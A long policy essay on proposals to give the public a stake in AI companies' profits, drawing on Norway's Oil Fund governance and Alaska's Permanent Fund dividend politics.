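OpenAI's policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. Policymakers and AI companies would work out together where the first money would come from, according to the passage quoted in *Noema*'s *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The fund could invest both in companies that build AI and in companies that use it. Separately from the fund, the paper proposes a form of representation in which workers would have formal input into how their employers use AI, according to the summary in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*.

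In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. According to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*, Sam Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to do the same. The government's stake in OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion. An annual payout of 5 percent would come to about $2.1 billion, or $6 per American. One percent of that payout, $21 million, would support a few good-sized advocacy groups but would not change the balance of lobbying in Washington. Altman's commitment is uncertain, since Cameron cites a later press report that he had privately denied any such plan.

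In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income. He also gives universal capital accounts as an option, but he does not propose a public fund of AI shares. He comes closer to representation when he proposes that anyone facing adverse action by the government, such as a prosecution, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. This could help people defend themselves, but it would not give them an organization to campaign for better rules.

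The findings in Sanders's bill overstate Anthropic's position by listing it among the supporters of a sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic published the idea in a collection of policy proposals, noting that they did not necessarily represent its views. The company's later framework, which shares the title of Amodei's essay, mentions sovereign wealth models only as an option to consider if unemployment reached unprecedented levels.

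President Trump has been warm but noncommittal. In June he said he would meet AI executives to talk about "giving back something to the public", the British magazine *Prospect* reports. When a TIME interviewer raised the subject in October, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." His administration has already taken stakes in other industries, including an $8.9 billion investment in the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a special share that gives the government a say in major decisions without a large holding. As of July, the Congressional Research Service had found no published details of a plan for AI companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect private deals to produce non-voting stakes, which this president or the next could give up without asking the public.

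The Labour MP Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund for Britain, which would expand the government's existing Sovereign AI fund (*A Piece of the Machine*, 2026). Britain has few large AI companies of its own to take shares in, so Byrne would charge for what the public contributes. In *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall*, published by *Progress*, he suggests that companies pay a proper price for scarce grid connections and royalties on valuable public data. Taxpayers would also earn a return when they shared the risk of an investment. The fund's dividends could go into savings accounts for young people.

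The article does not explain who would appoint the managers. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (2026), Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said an investment committee chooses companies for the existing fund without political interference. That may be a good way to pick investments, but it gives the public no say in how the fund uses its influence.

Byrne takes his slogan, "a piece of the machine", from Harry Bridges, who led America's west coast dockworkers in the 1960s. Bridges had the leverage to ask for a share of the gains from mechanization because his union could close the ports. Byrne's plan would give young people savings but no comparable union.

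### When the public profits from AI

The main objection to public ownership is that it would make the public less willing to restrain the companies. *Prospect* argues that a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would want the companies to succeed and hesitate to regulate them. It cites Norway, which lives partly on an oil fund and still issues Arctic drilling licences. Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) raises a more immediate worry, that the government would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* warns from the left that the public would own a profitable but toxic asset.

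On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, technology shares lost trillions of dollars in value as investors considered the prospect of stricter rules, according to *Tough regulations ahead?* (Business Today). For every trillion dollars that the companies in Sanders's fund lost, the public's half would fall by $500 billion. If prices stayed down, the yearly payout would fall by $25 billion, or about $73 per person. Companies fighting a new rule could cite that loss in their advertisements.

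Owning shares would seldom lead the public to accept a harmful policy if it weighed only its total gains and losses. If the public owned half of the companies' shares and eventually received half of their profits, it would come out ahead only if the companies gained more than twice what the public lost. If it owned 5 percent, they would have to gain more than 20 times as much. In the earlier example, where five firms gained $2 billion at the public's expense, half ownership would cut each person's loss from $20 to $10, but people would still be better off without the policy.

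The danger is greater when the harm falls on a minority. Suppose a policy costs one million workers $50,000 each and earns AI companies $20 billion. The workers would lose $50 billion in total, far more than the companies gain. But if the public owned half of the companies, its share of the gain would be $10 billion, or about $29 for each of 340 million people. Everyone except the workers would then have a small financial reason to support the policy, so the workers would need an organization even more.

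Supporters of the bill reply that the commission would have goals other than profit, and that its directors would have legal protection when they put those goals first. This would help inside the companies, but no such mandate would bind members of Congress, who write the laws and also spend the payout. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that a compulsory levy, with public votes and conflict-of-interest rules, is safer than a voluntary stake, which they regard as a bribe to hold off regulation. *Prospect* is also suspicious of Altman's offer of a 5 percent stake. OpenAI first approached the White House more than a year before the July reports, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so the offer was not simply a reaction to the delay of GPT-5.6 that summer.

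Governments already depend on companies' profits. The federal government taxes corporations' taxable profits at 21 percent, and Congress still regulates the companies that pay. But tax receipts usually respond slowly to a new rule, while share prices can fall the same day, and few people receive a yearly check that they can trace to corporate tax.

The fund could reduce the conflict by selling AI shares and buying a broad mix of investments, as OpenAI's paper suggests, but it would then have fewer votes in AI companies. Cameron asks why anyone who wants to regulate AI should do it through share ownership. Ordinary legislation seems better suited to rules that must apply to every company, and paying for advocacy would help the public get that legislation.

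The organizations could face the same conflict. If they received 1 percent of the payout, a campaign that lowered the value of AI companies by a tenth would cost them a combined $350 million a year. A fixed budget, adjusted for inflation, would prevent that loss.

### After the November elections

When Sanders introduced his bill, Roll Call said in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) that it was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Sanders would have to introduce the bill again in January, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, which would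 require dozens of Republicans even if every Democrat supported the bill.

Public ownership is also not at the top of the new majority's agenda. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects Democrats to press for laws on data centers, the safety of advanced models, cybersecurity, workers' welfare, civil rights and national security. Heffernan reports in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* that Sanders's first demand after the election was a national moratorium on data centers. But his bill would keep the moratorium in place until Congress passed laws that, among other things, shared AI's gains with workers.

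Trump still resists anything that might hold the industry back, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026). A voluntary deal like the one OpenAI discussed suits him better than a compulsory levy. But the Financial Times reported that such a deal might also need an act of Congress. If it does, Democrats could bargain over whether the public's shares carry votes, who casts them, and whether any of the money goes to organizations outside the government.

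## How Norway decides what its oil fund may do

Norway has faced many of these choices for thirty years. Its Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the Oil Fund, invests the state's oil and gas revenue abroad, mostly in shares. It is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, worth more than 22 trillion kroner, or about $2.3 trillion. Until November 2025, a small independent council could advise the fund to sell its shares in companies that did serious harm. Parliament then suspended the arrangement, largely because it feared the fund would have to sell Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet.

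### From parliament to the portfolio

The fund is a deposit account at the central bank, Norges Bank, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *Public Impact Fundamentals*. It has no legal existence of its own, and the finance ministry owns it on behalf of parliament and the Norwegian people. Parliament, the Storting, passes the law that governs the fund and must agree to any significant change of strategy. The ministry writes the guidelines, including the index of shares and bonds that the fund must follow fairly closely. The central bank's executive board carries out those guidelines and delegates the daily work to an investment arm. The arm's chief executive sets its policies and gives mandates to senior managers, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Governance model*. No organization outside the state appoints any of these officials.

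Norwegians can see much of how the fund is run. The ministry sends the Storting a white paper on the fund every spring, and the finance committee holds a hearing. *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global* (Bache 2026) is the central bank governor's opening statement at this year's hearing. The bank's investment arm reports its results every quarter, names the companies it owns and announces its votes five days before most shareholder meetings. A supervisory council appointed by the Storting checks the bank's accounts and its compliance with the law.

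In 2001, Jens Stoltenberg's first government introduced a guideline that limits spending from the fund. Over time, the state should take out no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government now puts at 3 percent a year. Three percent of the fund's 22 trillion kroner is 660 billion kroner ($69 billion), or about 118,000 kroner ($12,300) for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. According to the government's *Executive summary* of the 2026 white paper, withdrawals in a normal year should be well below that so that the state can spend more in a deep recession or after a market crash. Even so, the fund is paying for about 27 percent of the 2026 central government budget.

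The guideline isn't a law, and a majority in the Storting could ignore it in any budget. Its 3 percent rate is also stricter than the 5 percent payout in Sanders's bill. At 3 percent, his $7 trillion fund would pay out $210 billion a year instead of $350 billion, and a 1 percent share of the payout for organizations would be $2.1 billion instead of $3.5 billion.

### The Council on Ethics

The finance ministry appoints the council's five members after the central bank nominates them. According to ForUM's *Hvor ansvarlig er Oljefondet*, they sit as individual experts rather than as delegates of parties, unions or other groups. They apply criteria that the Storting first approved in 2004. Some of these concern products, such as tobacco and nuclear weapons, and others concern conduct, such as contributing to serious violations of human rights.

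Before the suspension, the council investigated companies, often for months or years, and then advised the central bank's board to exclude them or put them under observation. The board made the final decision and usually followed the advice, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*. Once the fund had sold its shares in a company, the council published its full reasoning. Hundreds of other investors used the council's work as a guide, so an exclusion could hurt a company well beyond the loss of one shareholder.

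In 2014, News in English reported that the finance minister, Siv Jensen, planned to disband the council and give more responsibility to the central bank. The council survived, but the final decision on exclusions moved from the ministry to the bank the next year. This made politicians less involved in decisions about individual companies, though they could still change the rules.

### Why parliament stopped the exclusions

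In August 2025 the fund was under political pressure in Norway to sell more shares. *Oil Fund’s Israeli sell-off begins*, from News in English, reports that newspapers had revealed the fund's stake in a company that serviced Israeli fighter jets, and that Stoltenberg, back as finance minister, welcomed the first sales of Israeli shares as an important step. Later that month, on the council's advice, the central bank excluded several Israeli banks and the American manufacturer Caterpillar, whose bulldozers the Israeli military had used to destroy Palestinian property.

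The fund sold $2.4 billion of Caterpillar shares, about an eighth of one percent of its holdings. The US State Department said it was "very troubled", and a Republican senator suggested tariffs on Norway, according to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*. Stoltenberg feared that the Caterpillar decision would become a "template" for selling technology shares worth as much as $230 billion, as he explained in Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025). Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet provided services to the Israeli government, and the fund's shares in those three alone were worth $103 billion.

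On November 4 the Storting voted 85 to 17 to stop the exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. The Labour government went against its usual allies on the left and relied on conservative votes, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025). Under the temporary rules, the council passes information about companies to the central bank but doesn't recommend exclusion. It also no longer publishes its new risk assessments, according to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. By mid-October 2026 the fund had not excluded another company on ethical grounds.

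The danger was smaller than the sums in this dispute make it look. If the fund were forced to sell $230 billion of shares, it would receive the money and invest it elsewhere. It would lose only whatever the sale did to the share prices and any higher returns it missed afterward. The central bank estimates that leaving out Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would have cost the fund 533 billion kroner in missed returns between 2012 and 2025, according to Dagens PS's *Förslaget*. The fund earned about 2,400 billion kroner in 2025 alone, according to European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management*. If the fund were 533 billion kroner smaller today, the 3 percent guideline would allow about 16 billion kroner less spending a year, out of 660 billion.

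Ten companies, mostly American technology giants, make up more than a fifth of the fund's share portfolio. One of Stoltenberg's worries was that rules that excluded one of them for its cloud contracts might soon exclude others. He argued that the fund would then no longer be the broad index fund the Storting had set up.

It is hard to tell how much the technology shares mattered compared with American pressure. The government denies that it acted out of fear of upsetting the United States, where the fund has more than half of its assets. But the Caterpillar sale was tiny for the fund and still provoked the American government, so a finance minister might have wanted to prevent further exclusions, even of small companies. The two motives also overlap, because American retaliation could have damaged the same investments.

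### What the review proposed

The government gave the review to a nine-member committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of the central bank. In its report of October 15, 2026, the committee proposed making much of the temporary system permanent. The council would still judge whether a company posed an unacceptable risk of serious ethical breaches, but the central bank would decide how to respond. The bank would normally first use its position as a shareholder to try to change the company's behavior, and exclude the company only if that failed, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The committee would also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones, according to Tveitdal's *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026). It would lift the ban on investing in nuclear-weapons makers from allied countries that belong to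 the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

Under the proposals on openness, the bank would go on publishing the names of excluded companies and its reasons for excluding them. But the council's advice to the bank would stay secret, according to *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026). The public would therefore not learn which companies the fund had kept after a warning from the council, and an outside group would find it much harder to argue that the bank was treating a large holding leniently.

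None of this is final. The public can comment until January 15, 2027, according to Valori's *Norvegia, il fondo sovrano cede alle pressioni statunitensi*, and the government plans to take its own proposals to the Storting in the spring. The council's chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, has said he will resign if the government adopts the changes. He argues that the old system kept politics out of decisions about individual companies and that the new one would leave the council powerless, according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026).

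The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* argues that a company can become large enough to be safe from divestment whatever it does. The order of events fits this reading, since the council could exclude Caterpillar but the Storting changed the rules before the council could exclude Microsoft. The technology companies may not have needed to lobby anyone, because the state's own budget gave ministers a reason to protect the shares.

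GlobalCapital takes the opposite, also reasonable, view that elected politicians should make a decision that affects a quarter of the state's revenue and its foreign relations. The Storting acted in the open and by a large majority, so the fund remained under democratic control. But control by voters does not guarantee independence from companies, because voters who live partly on a company's profits may not want to confront it.

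It would probably be harder to keep an AI fund independent. Norway's fund invests in more than 7,000 companies and owns about 1.5 percent of the average listed company in the world. Sanders's fund would own half of a much smaller group of companies, all exposed to the same industry. Its commission would have duties other than profit. Norway's fund had such duties too, but the Storting suspended them about ten weeks after the fund excluded Caterpillar, once they seemed likely to become expensive. If an ordinary majority could change the rules that reserved part of a fund for the companies' critics, it could suspend them just as easily.

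### Who pays for parties and associations

Norwegians do not receive a dividend from the fund. By law, money can leave it only as a transfer to the state budget, after a vote in the Storting. The fund's managers therefore cannot pay a campaign group, although the fund indirectly helps pay for everything the state supports.

Political parties get annual state grants under a separate law. Nine-tenths of the national grant is distributed according to how many votes each party won at the last election. The rest goes in equal amounts to parties that won at least 2.5 percent of the vote or a seat in the Storting. Parties also collect dues and donations, including union money for Labour, but public grants usually provide more than half of their income.

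Associations rely on dues, gifts, ministry grants and profits from the state gambling company, most of which go to sport. Unions rely mainly on dues, which members can partly deduct from their taxable income. None of these payments rises or falls automatically with the price of Microsoft shares, so Norwegian groups have some of the protection that a fixed budget would give groups financed by an AI fund.

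Norwegian unions and civil society organizations use their freedom to criticize the Oil Fund. The Norwegian Confederation of Trade Unions commissioned its own study of the fund's ethics, *Responsible Asset Management of Norway's "Oil Fund"* (Grova, 2026), while the review was under way. Seven civil society organizations paid for an assembly of 56 citizens in 2025 to discuss how Norway should use its wealth. Norwegian People's Aid, which gets much of its money from the state, condemned the proposal on nuclear weapons on the day it came out. Its leader, Raymond Johansen, used to be a junior minister for the party that now governs.

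These groups could not prevent the suspension, although Norway's workers and associations are among the best organized in the world and had allies in the Storting. The vote went 85 to 17 against them. The money at stake for the state, and perhaps the threat from Washington, mattered more.

### Institutions before oil

A common explanation for Norway's success is that it was already a well-run democracy when the oil arrived. It had a constitution from 1814, governments that answered to parliament from 1884 and votes for all women from 1913. It also had strong unions and a professional civil service long before companies found the first big oil field in 1969. On this account, Norway could put the money under democratic control because nobody could grab it. Researchers have compared many countries to test whether oil wealth weakens democracy where such institutions are missing.

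The timing supports the argument, and strong institutions may be necessary for a good fund, but Norway also needed politicians who agreed to save. In the 1970s it borrowed against future oil revenue. The Storting created the fund only in 1990, the first deposit came in 1996, and the spending guideline followed in 2001. Britain found oil in the same sea at about the same time, with institutions at least as old, but never set up a national fund, which is why Byrne writes of a squandered windfall.

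The fund also needed luck. In *Hvordan skal Statens pensjonsfond utland best møte en endret verden?* (2022), Sverdrup, who later sat on Gjedrem's committee, calls the fund a democratic achievement but gives some of the credit to globalization, falling interest rates and a long period of low international tension. The fund grew almost every year in its early decades, so it required few sacrifices from anyone and did not test the institutions around it very hard.

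Norway also had strong bargaining power over the oil companies because the oil lay under its own seabed. A company that disliked the taxes could leave but could not take the oil with it. Norway has no such power over Microsoft, because it is one small shareholder among many and the company's home government is a powerful ally. The United States would be better placed with an AI fund, since Congress can regulate the companies whose shares the public would own. But it would have to build the fund when those companies were already rich and well represented in Washington, whereas Norway's institutions were in place long before its oil industry.

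## What Alaska's oil dividend did for citizens' political power

Alaska also saves part of its oil revenue, but unlike Norway it pays every resident a yearly dividend, which has come from the Alaska Permanent Fund since 1982. Sanders's bill cites this dividend as a precedent. Jay Hammond, the governor who oversaw the fund's creation, hoped that people who received a dividend would stop politicians from raiding the fund. If people reliably defend a universal payment, an AI dividend could give the public some political power without anyone having to pay for organizations. Alaskans did defend their dividend when politicians asked them to vote on it in 1999. Since 2016, though, politicians have repeatedly paid less than the formula in state law provides, and the people who lost the money have not built an organization strong enough to get it back.

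### How Alaska sets the dividend

In 1976 Alaskans voted by about two to one to write the fund into the state constitution. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and lease payments must go into it. The rule excludes oil companies' property and income taxes, and as a share of all these revenues combined, the minimum deposit is closer to 11 percent. In the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Half a Century of the Alaska Permanent Fund* (2026), the fund's trustees describe the amendment as a way to turn a finite resource into lasting wealth. The state may never spend the principal, but legislators can spend the investment earnings by a simple majority vote.

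The governor appoints all six of the fund's trustees, two of whom run state departments, so dividend recipients don't elect any of them. The trustees oversee the investments but have no control over the size of the dividend.

State law contains a formula for the dividend. The state adds up the fund's realized income over five years, takes 21 percent of the total, and sets aside half of the result for dividends. If the fund earned $4 billion a year, the five-year total would be $20 billion and the dividends would come to $2.1 billion, or $3,500 for each of 600,000 people. The state followed the formula for more than three decades, and the payments ranged from $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015.

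Alaska's 2026 oil dividend was $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

### The vote of 1999

In early 1999 oil was so cheap that Alaska had a budget gap of more than $1 billion. Governor Tony Knowles, a Democrat, and the Republican leaders of the Legislature agreed to spend some of the Permanent Fund's earnings on public services. They put the plan to an advisory vote on September 14. Under the plan, dividends would have been about $1,740 for two years and then dropped to about $1,340, as Clarke (1999) reported in *Knowles signs Permanent Fund advisory vote bill; campaign is on*.

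Business and labor groups formed the "yes" committee, mostly because they disliked the alternatives, such as an income tax or a sales tax. The campaign had $552,000, a third of it from major oil companies, according to Deseret News' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*. On the "no" side, an auto mechanic from Kenai registered a group called Save Your Dividend, and two similar groups joined it. In *Strange bedfellows start campaigning on advisory vote* (Elton, 1999), a state senator predicted that the "no" groups would have to scramble for small donations.

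In 1999, 83 percent of Alaska's voters rejected a plan to use the Permanent Fund to balance the state budget, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Permanent Fund to Balance State Budget Advisory Question (1999)*. The vote was advisory, but politicians dropped the plan, and no governor cut the dividend for another 17 years.

Olson's free-rider problem hardly mattered here. Politicians had put the question directly to the voters, so the opponents didn't need to lobby, sue or bargain. Voting took little effort, and anyone could understand a loss of $400 a year. A pollster told Clarke that the argument against the plan would fit on a bumper sticker. The plan was already losing by 66 percent to 24 in the early polling that Elton cites, so the "yes" campaign's money seems to have changed few minds.

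Alaskans had an easier choice than the budget gap suggests, because oil had recovered to about $23 a barrel by the time they voted. The "no" side disagreed about what to do with the budget. Conservatives wanted to cut spending, environmentalists wanted higher taxes on oil companies, and others wanted an income tax. Voters could reject a proposal but had no way to choose among these alternatives in the vote.

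### The cuts since 2016

Oil prices fell again, from an average of about $108 a barrel in the 2014 budget year to about $50 three years later. By early 2016 the state had a deficit of $3.8 billion. This time the people who wanted to spend the fund's earnings had a well-financed organization and focused on legislators.

*Alaska budget reform coalition adds allies and ramps Juneau lobbying effort* (Anchorage Daily News, 2016) describes Alaska's Future, a group led by the president of the telecommunications company GCI. Its backers included a contractors' association and the state branches of a national teachers' union and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The AFL-CIO expected to give more than $100,000. The group paid two lobbyists $30,000 each, and its representatives and union lobbyists met about 30 legislators in one week. They brought polling to show that voters would not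 punish politicians for using the fund. Some House Democrats were hostile, and one complained that some of the richest people in the state were hiring consultants to tell legislators to cut the dividend.

The unions had good reason to join because many of their members worked in schools, public agencies, or state-funded construction, and a budget collapse would have cost them far more than a smaller dividend.

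The Legislature did not pass a lasting plan that year. But in June Governor Bill Walker, an independent, used his veto to cut the money for dividends from $1.362 billion to $695.65 million, according to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). Each person received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. Legislators met in July but did not vote on overriding the veto.

That winter, 12 lawmakers and activists started Permanent Fund Defenders, according to Basic Income News. In *Dividend is vital to protection of Alaska's Permanent Fund*, Hickel and Faulkner (2017) set out the group's main demand, a constitutional amendment to guarantee the dividend and its formula. The group had no office or paid staff. Its online appeal raised $5,254 from 82 people in 20 months, against a goal of $99,500.

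The veto had cost Alaskans $666 million in one year, or more than $1,000 per dividend recipient. Only about one recipient in 8,000 gave to the appeal, and those who did gave an average of $64. The appeal raised about a sixth of what Alaska's Future paid one lobbyist, though the group may have had other income. That so few people gave after losing so much closely fits Olson's theory.

Two of the group's leaders, the former legislators Rick Halford and Clem Tillion, also sued the state with Bill Wielechowski, a sitting Democratic senator and lawyer who argued the case himself. They claimed that the 1976 amendment allowed the dividend formula to operate without a yearly decision by the Legislature. The court ruled against them in August 2017. Alaska's constitution generally forbids setting revenue aside for one purpose, and the judges held that the amendment made no exception for the fund's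 earnings. The ruling made dividends "subject to normal appropriation and veto budgetary processes", as quoted in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*. The formula remained in statute, but legislators no longer had to follow it.

In 2018 the Legislature passed a rule limiting what it may take from the fund each year to 5.25 percent of the fund's average value, falling to 5 percent after three years. The average covers the first five of the previous six years, so when the fund is growing, the limit is a smaller share of its current value. The rule protects the fund from overspending, but it did not settle how much of the withdrawal should go to dividends. In an appeal to supporters, *CALL FOR PRO-PFD ACTION! WILL YOU DO YOUR PART?* (2019), Permanent Fund Defenders claimed to have stopped politicians from changing the dividend law. The law had survived, but the Legislature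 had stopped obeying it. It paid a dividend of $1,100 in 2017, when the formula would have given more than $2,300, and $1,600 in 2018 instead of about $2,700.

The dividend's supporters did better in elections for governor. Mike Dunleavy, a Republican, won in 2018 after promising full dividends, and again in 2022. The Sightline Institute attributes his re-election largely to his support for the dividend. But his most important early backers were his brother and a property developer, not an organization of dividend recipients. The two gave $725,000 to an outside group that campaigned for him in 2018, according to Alaska Public Media's *Meet the two men who have spent $700,000* (2018). The developer described salmon management as his "No. 1 issue", so the dividend gained a powerful champion partly because of a rich donor's interest in a different issue.

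Even a governor who supported the formula could not restore it, because Alaska's governor can veto spending but cannot increase it. High oil prices helped produce a $3,284 dividend in 2022. By 2025 the dividend had fallen to $1,000, the smallest ever after inflation, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026).

For 2026 Dunleavy proposed a dividend of about $3,600, roughly what the formula would have required. A House committee approved about $3,800, which would have required taking nearly $1.5 billion from the state's savings. On the House floor, three Republicans from the minority helped the mostly Democratic majority remove that plan, as KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026) reports. The House settled on about $1,500, and the Senate wanted less.

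The Senate's leaders had a reasonable case. One of them, Bert Stedman, asked whether people wanted a school for their children or large dividend checks, according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). The fund sent the state $3.8 billion in its last budget year, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators could spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The $1,000 dividends of 2025 took about a sixth of that sum, and most of the rest paid for services that Alaskans would otherwise have to fund through taxes. But economists compare dividend cuts to a regressive tax, because $1,000 is a much larger share of a poor family's income. A cut of $2,600 per person would cost any family of four $10,400, rich or poor.

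Hammond's plan has protected the fund but not the dividend. The fund was worth $91.9 billion in 2026 and still has its constitutional protection.

### Larger dividends and turnout

The dividend may still have given Alaskans more political power by getting them to vote. In a 2022 article in *Political Science Research and Methods*, the political scientist Hannah Loeffler compared the change in Alaska's turnout after the first dividend in 1982 with the change in every other state and Washington, D.C., using November elections from 1978 to 2000. The difference between the two changes is the dividend's effect if Alaska's turnout would otherwise have followed the same trend as elsewhere.

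| Elections compared | Effect of introducing the dividend on turnout | Effect of each extra $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1982 | +8.3 to +18.2 points | +7.6 points |
| 1978–1990 | +4.2 to +5.9 points | +4.8 points |
| 1978–2000 | +6.2 to +6.8 points | +4.3 points |

The ranges come from using different controls, such as population, income and unemployment. The extra $1,000 is in 2016 dollars. Loeffler found that the effects were largest among people with little education and also large among Native Alaskans. She suggests that the money made voting easier for poorer people, and that a payment to everyone made them feel included by the state.

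Loeffler's short-term estimate is very unstable, since it more than doubles when she adds controls. She also checked her results against a large census survey of individual voters. With full controls, the effect over the longer periods was less than 1 point, and she could not distinguish it from zero.

Alaska was the only state to introduce a dividend, so anything else that brought more Alaskans to the polls after 1980 could be mistaken for an effect of the dividend. In November 1982, for example, Alaskans voted on whether to repeal a law that gave priority to subsistence hunting and fishing. That question was very important to many Native voters and could explain part of that year's jump in turnout, but not a rise that lasted until 2000.

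Loeffler doubts that people voted to defend the dividend, because she believes it was never politically contested. The 1999 vote, held during the period she studied, contradicts that belief, but it took place in September, so her November turnout figures do not include it.

More recent work supports a link between the size of the check and turnout. *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout* (James, Rivera and Smith, 2025) finds that a 10 percent larger dividend, about $190 more, raises turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points. The effect is strongest among the young and the poor, and survey data in the paper suggest that the money makes people less apathetic. Loeffler also found that poorer people respond more, but found a larger effect among older people. If turnout also falls when the dividend shrinks, a cut would discourage some of the people who would lose most from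 it from voting.

Alaskans also used the dividend to make voting easier. In 2016 they approved a measure that registers eligible people to vote when they apply for their dividend, unless they opt out, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Voter Registration via the Permanent Fund Dividend Application, Ballot Measure 1* (2016). Supporters expected it to add up to 70,000 voters to rolls of about 500,000. Organizations paid for the campaign, including a teachers' union, a Washington foundation and the oil company BP, according to Herz's *Group seeking to link voter registration with PFD reports big donations* (2016). Doyon, a corporation owned by Native people from Alaska's interior, was also an early donor, giving $5,000, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Native groups, unions put cash behind effort link PFD voter registration* (2015).

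### Corporations that pay dividends and take part in politics

Doyon is one of the regional corporations that Congress created through the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971. Native land claims were blocking a pipeline that oil companies wanted to build across the state. The Act ended those claims in return for $962.5 million and about 44 million acres. The money and land went to 12 regional corporations in Alaska and about 200 village corporations. A thirteenth regional corporation, for Natives living elsewhere, received only money. Alaska Natives alive when the Act became law could enroll and usually received 100 shares in their regional corporation.

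Shareholders elect the directors and receive dividends when the business can afford them, but they normally cannot sell their shares. Each regional corporation must share 70 percent of what it earns from timber and minerals on its land among the 12 regions, so regions with little oil or timber still get some income.

A Permanent Fund recipient who wants a lobbyist has to persuade other recipients to help pay for one. A Native corporation can hire one before it pays any dividends, so every shareholder bears part of the cost. Shareholders who dislike the spending can vote against the directors. The arrangement avoids Olson's free-rider problem in much the same way as a fund that reserves money for representation before it pays the public.

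Regional corporations have helped finance the Alaska Federation of Natives, a statewide organization that also includes tribes and nonprofit groups. One of the Act's most dangerous provisions would have let shareholders sell their shares to outsiders from the end of 1991. The federation persuaded Congress to change it, and in 1987 Congress kept the ban on sales unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. In 2010 Native corporations financed a group that spent more than $1 million to help Senator Lisa Murkowski win as a write-in candidate after she lost the Republican primary. These efforts concerned land, ownership and who would represent Alaska in Washington, rather than larger checks.

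But Native leaders founded the federation in 1966, before the corporations existed. It pressed for the settlement with loans from the Native village of Tyonek, which had oil money, and from the Yakama Nation in Washington State. The corporations' money sustained a movement that already existed. An AI fund that gave shares to people with no such movement might produce companies that paid dividends and did little else.

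Critics also object that the Act extinguished Native hunting and fishing rights based on ancestral use of the land, and that it gave the land to companies instead of tribal governments. Another complaint is that children born after the Act passed received no shares unless they inherited them or existing shareholders voted to issue new ones. Only some corporations issued new shares, so many younger Native people cannot vote for the directors who claim to represent their region.

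A company that has to make a profit may also want things that some Native people oppose. The Arctic Slope Regional Corporation, for example, supports oil drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, which many Gwich'in people oppose because they depend on the caribou that calve there. It also left the Alaska Federation of Natives in 2019, and a shared organization becomes weaker when a rich member can leave.

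In the dispute over the Permanent Fund, executives from two Native companies, NANA Development Corporation and Cook Inlet Region, were among the leaders of Alaska's Future in 2016. The Aleut Corporation also endorsed it. The plan they supported would probably have reduced dividends, which cut poverty among rural Indigenous Alaskans from 28 percent to less than 22 percent, according to an estimate published in *Poverty & Public Policy* in 2024. The executives may have been right that villages would lose even more if the state cut schools and other services. But a poor shareholder could reasonably have disagreed, and voting for directors is an imprecise way to influence one decision.

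### Defending a check and taxing oil

Higher oil taxes are the obvious alternative to dividend cuts, and Alaskans have voted on them twice since the 1999 election. In 2014 Wielechowski led an attempt to repeal a tax cut for oil companies. Opponents of the repeal had about $10 million and supporters about $330,000, according to an Associated Press story in the Washington Times (2014). In 2020 another group proposed higher taxes on the state's largest oil fields. It raised $1.66 million, while its opponents raised $20.94 million, much of it from five oil and gas companies, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska North Slope Oil Production Tax Increase Initiative (2020)*.

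| Vote | Money for "yes" | Money for "no" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
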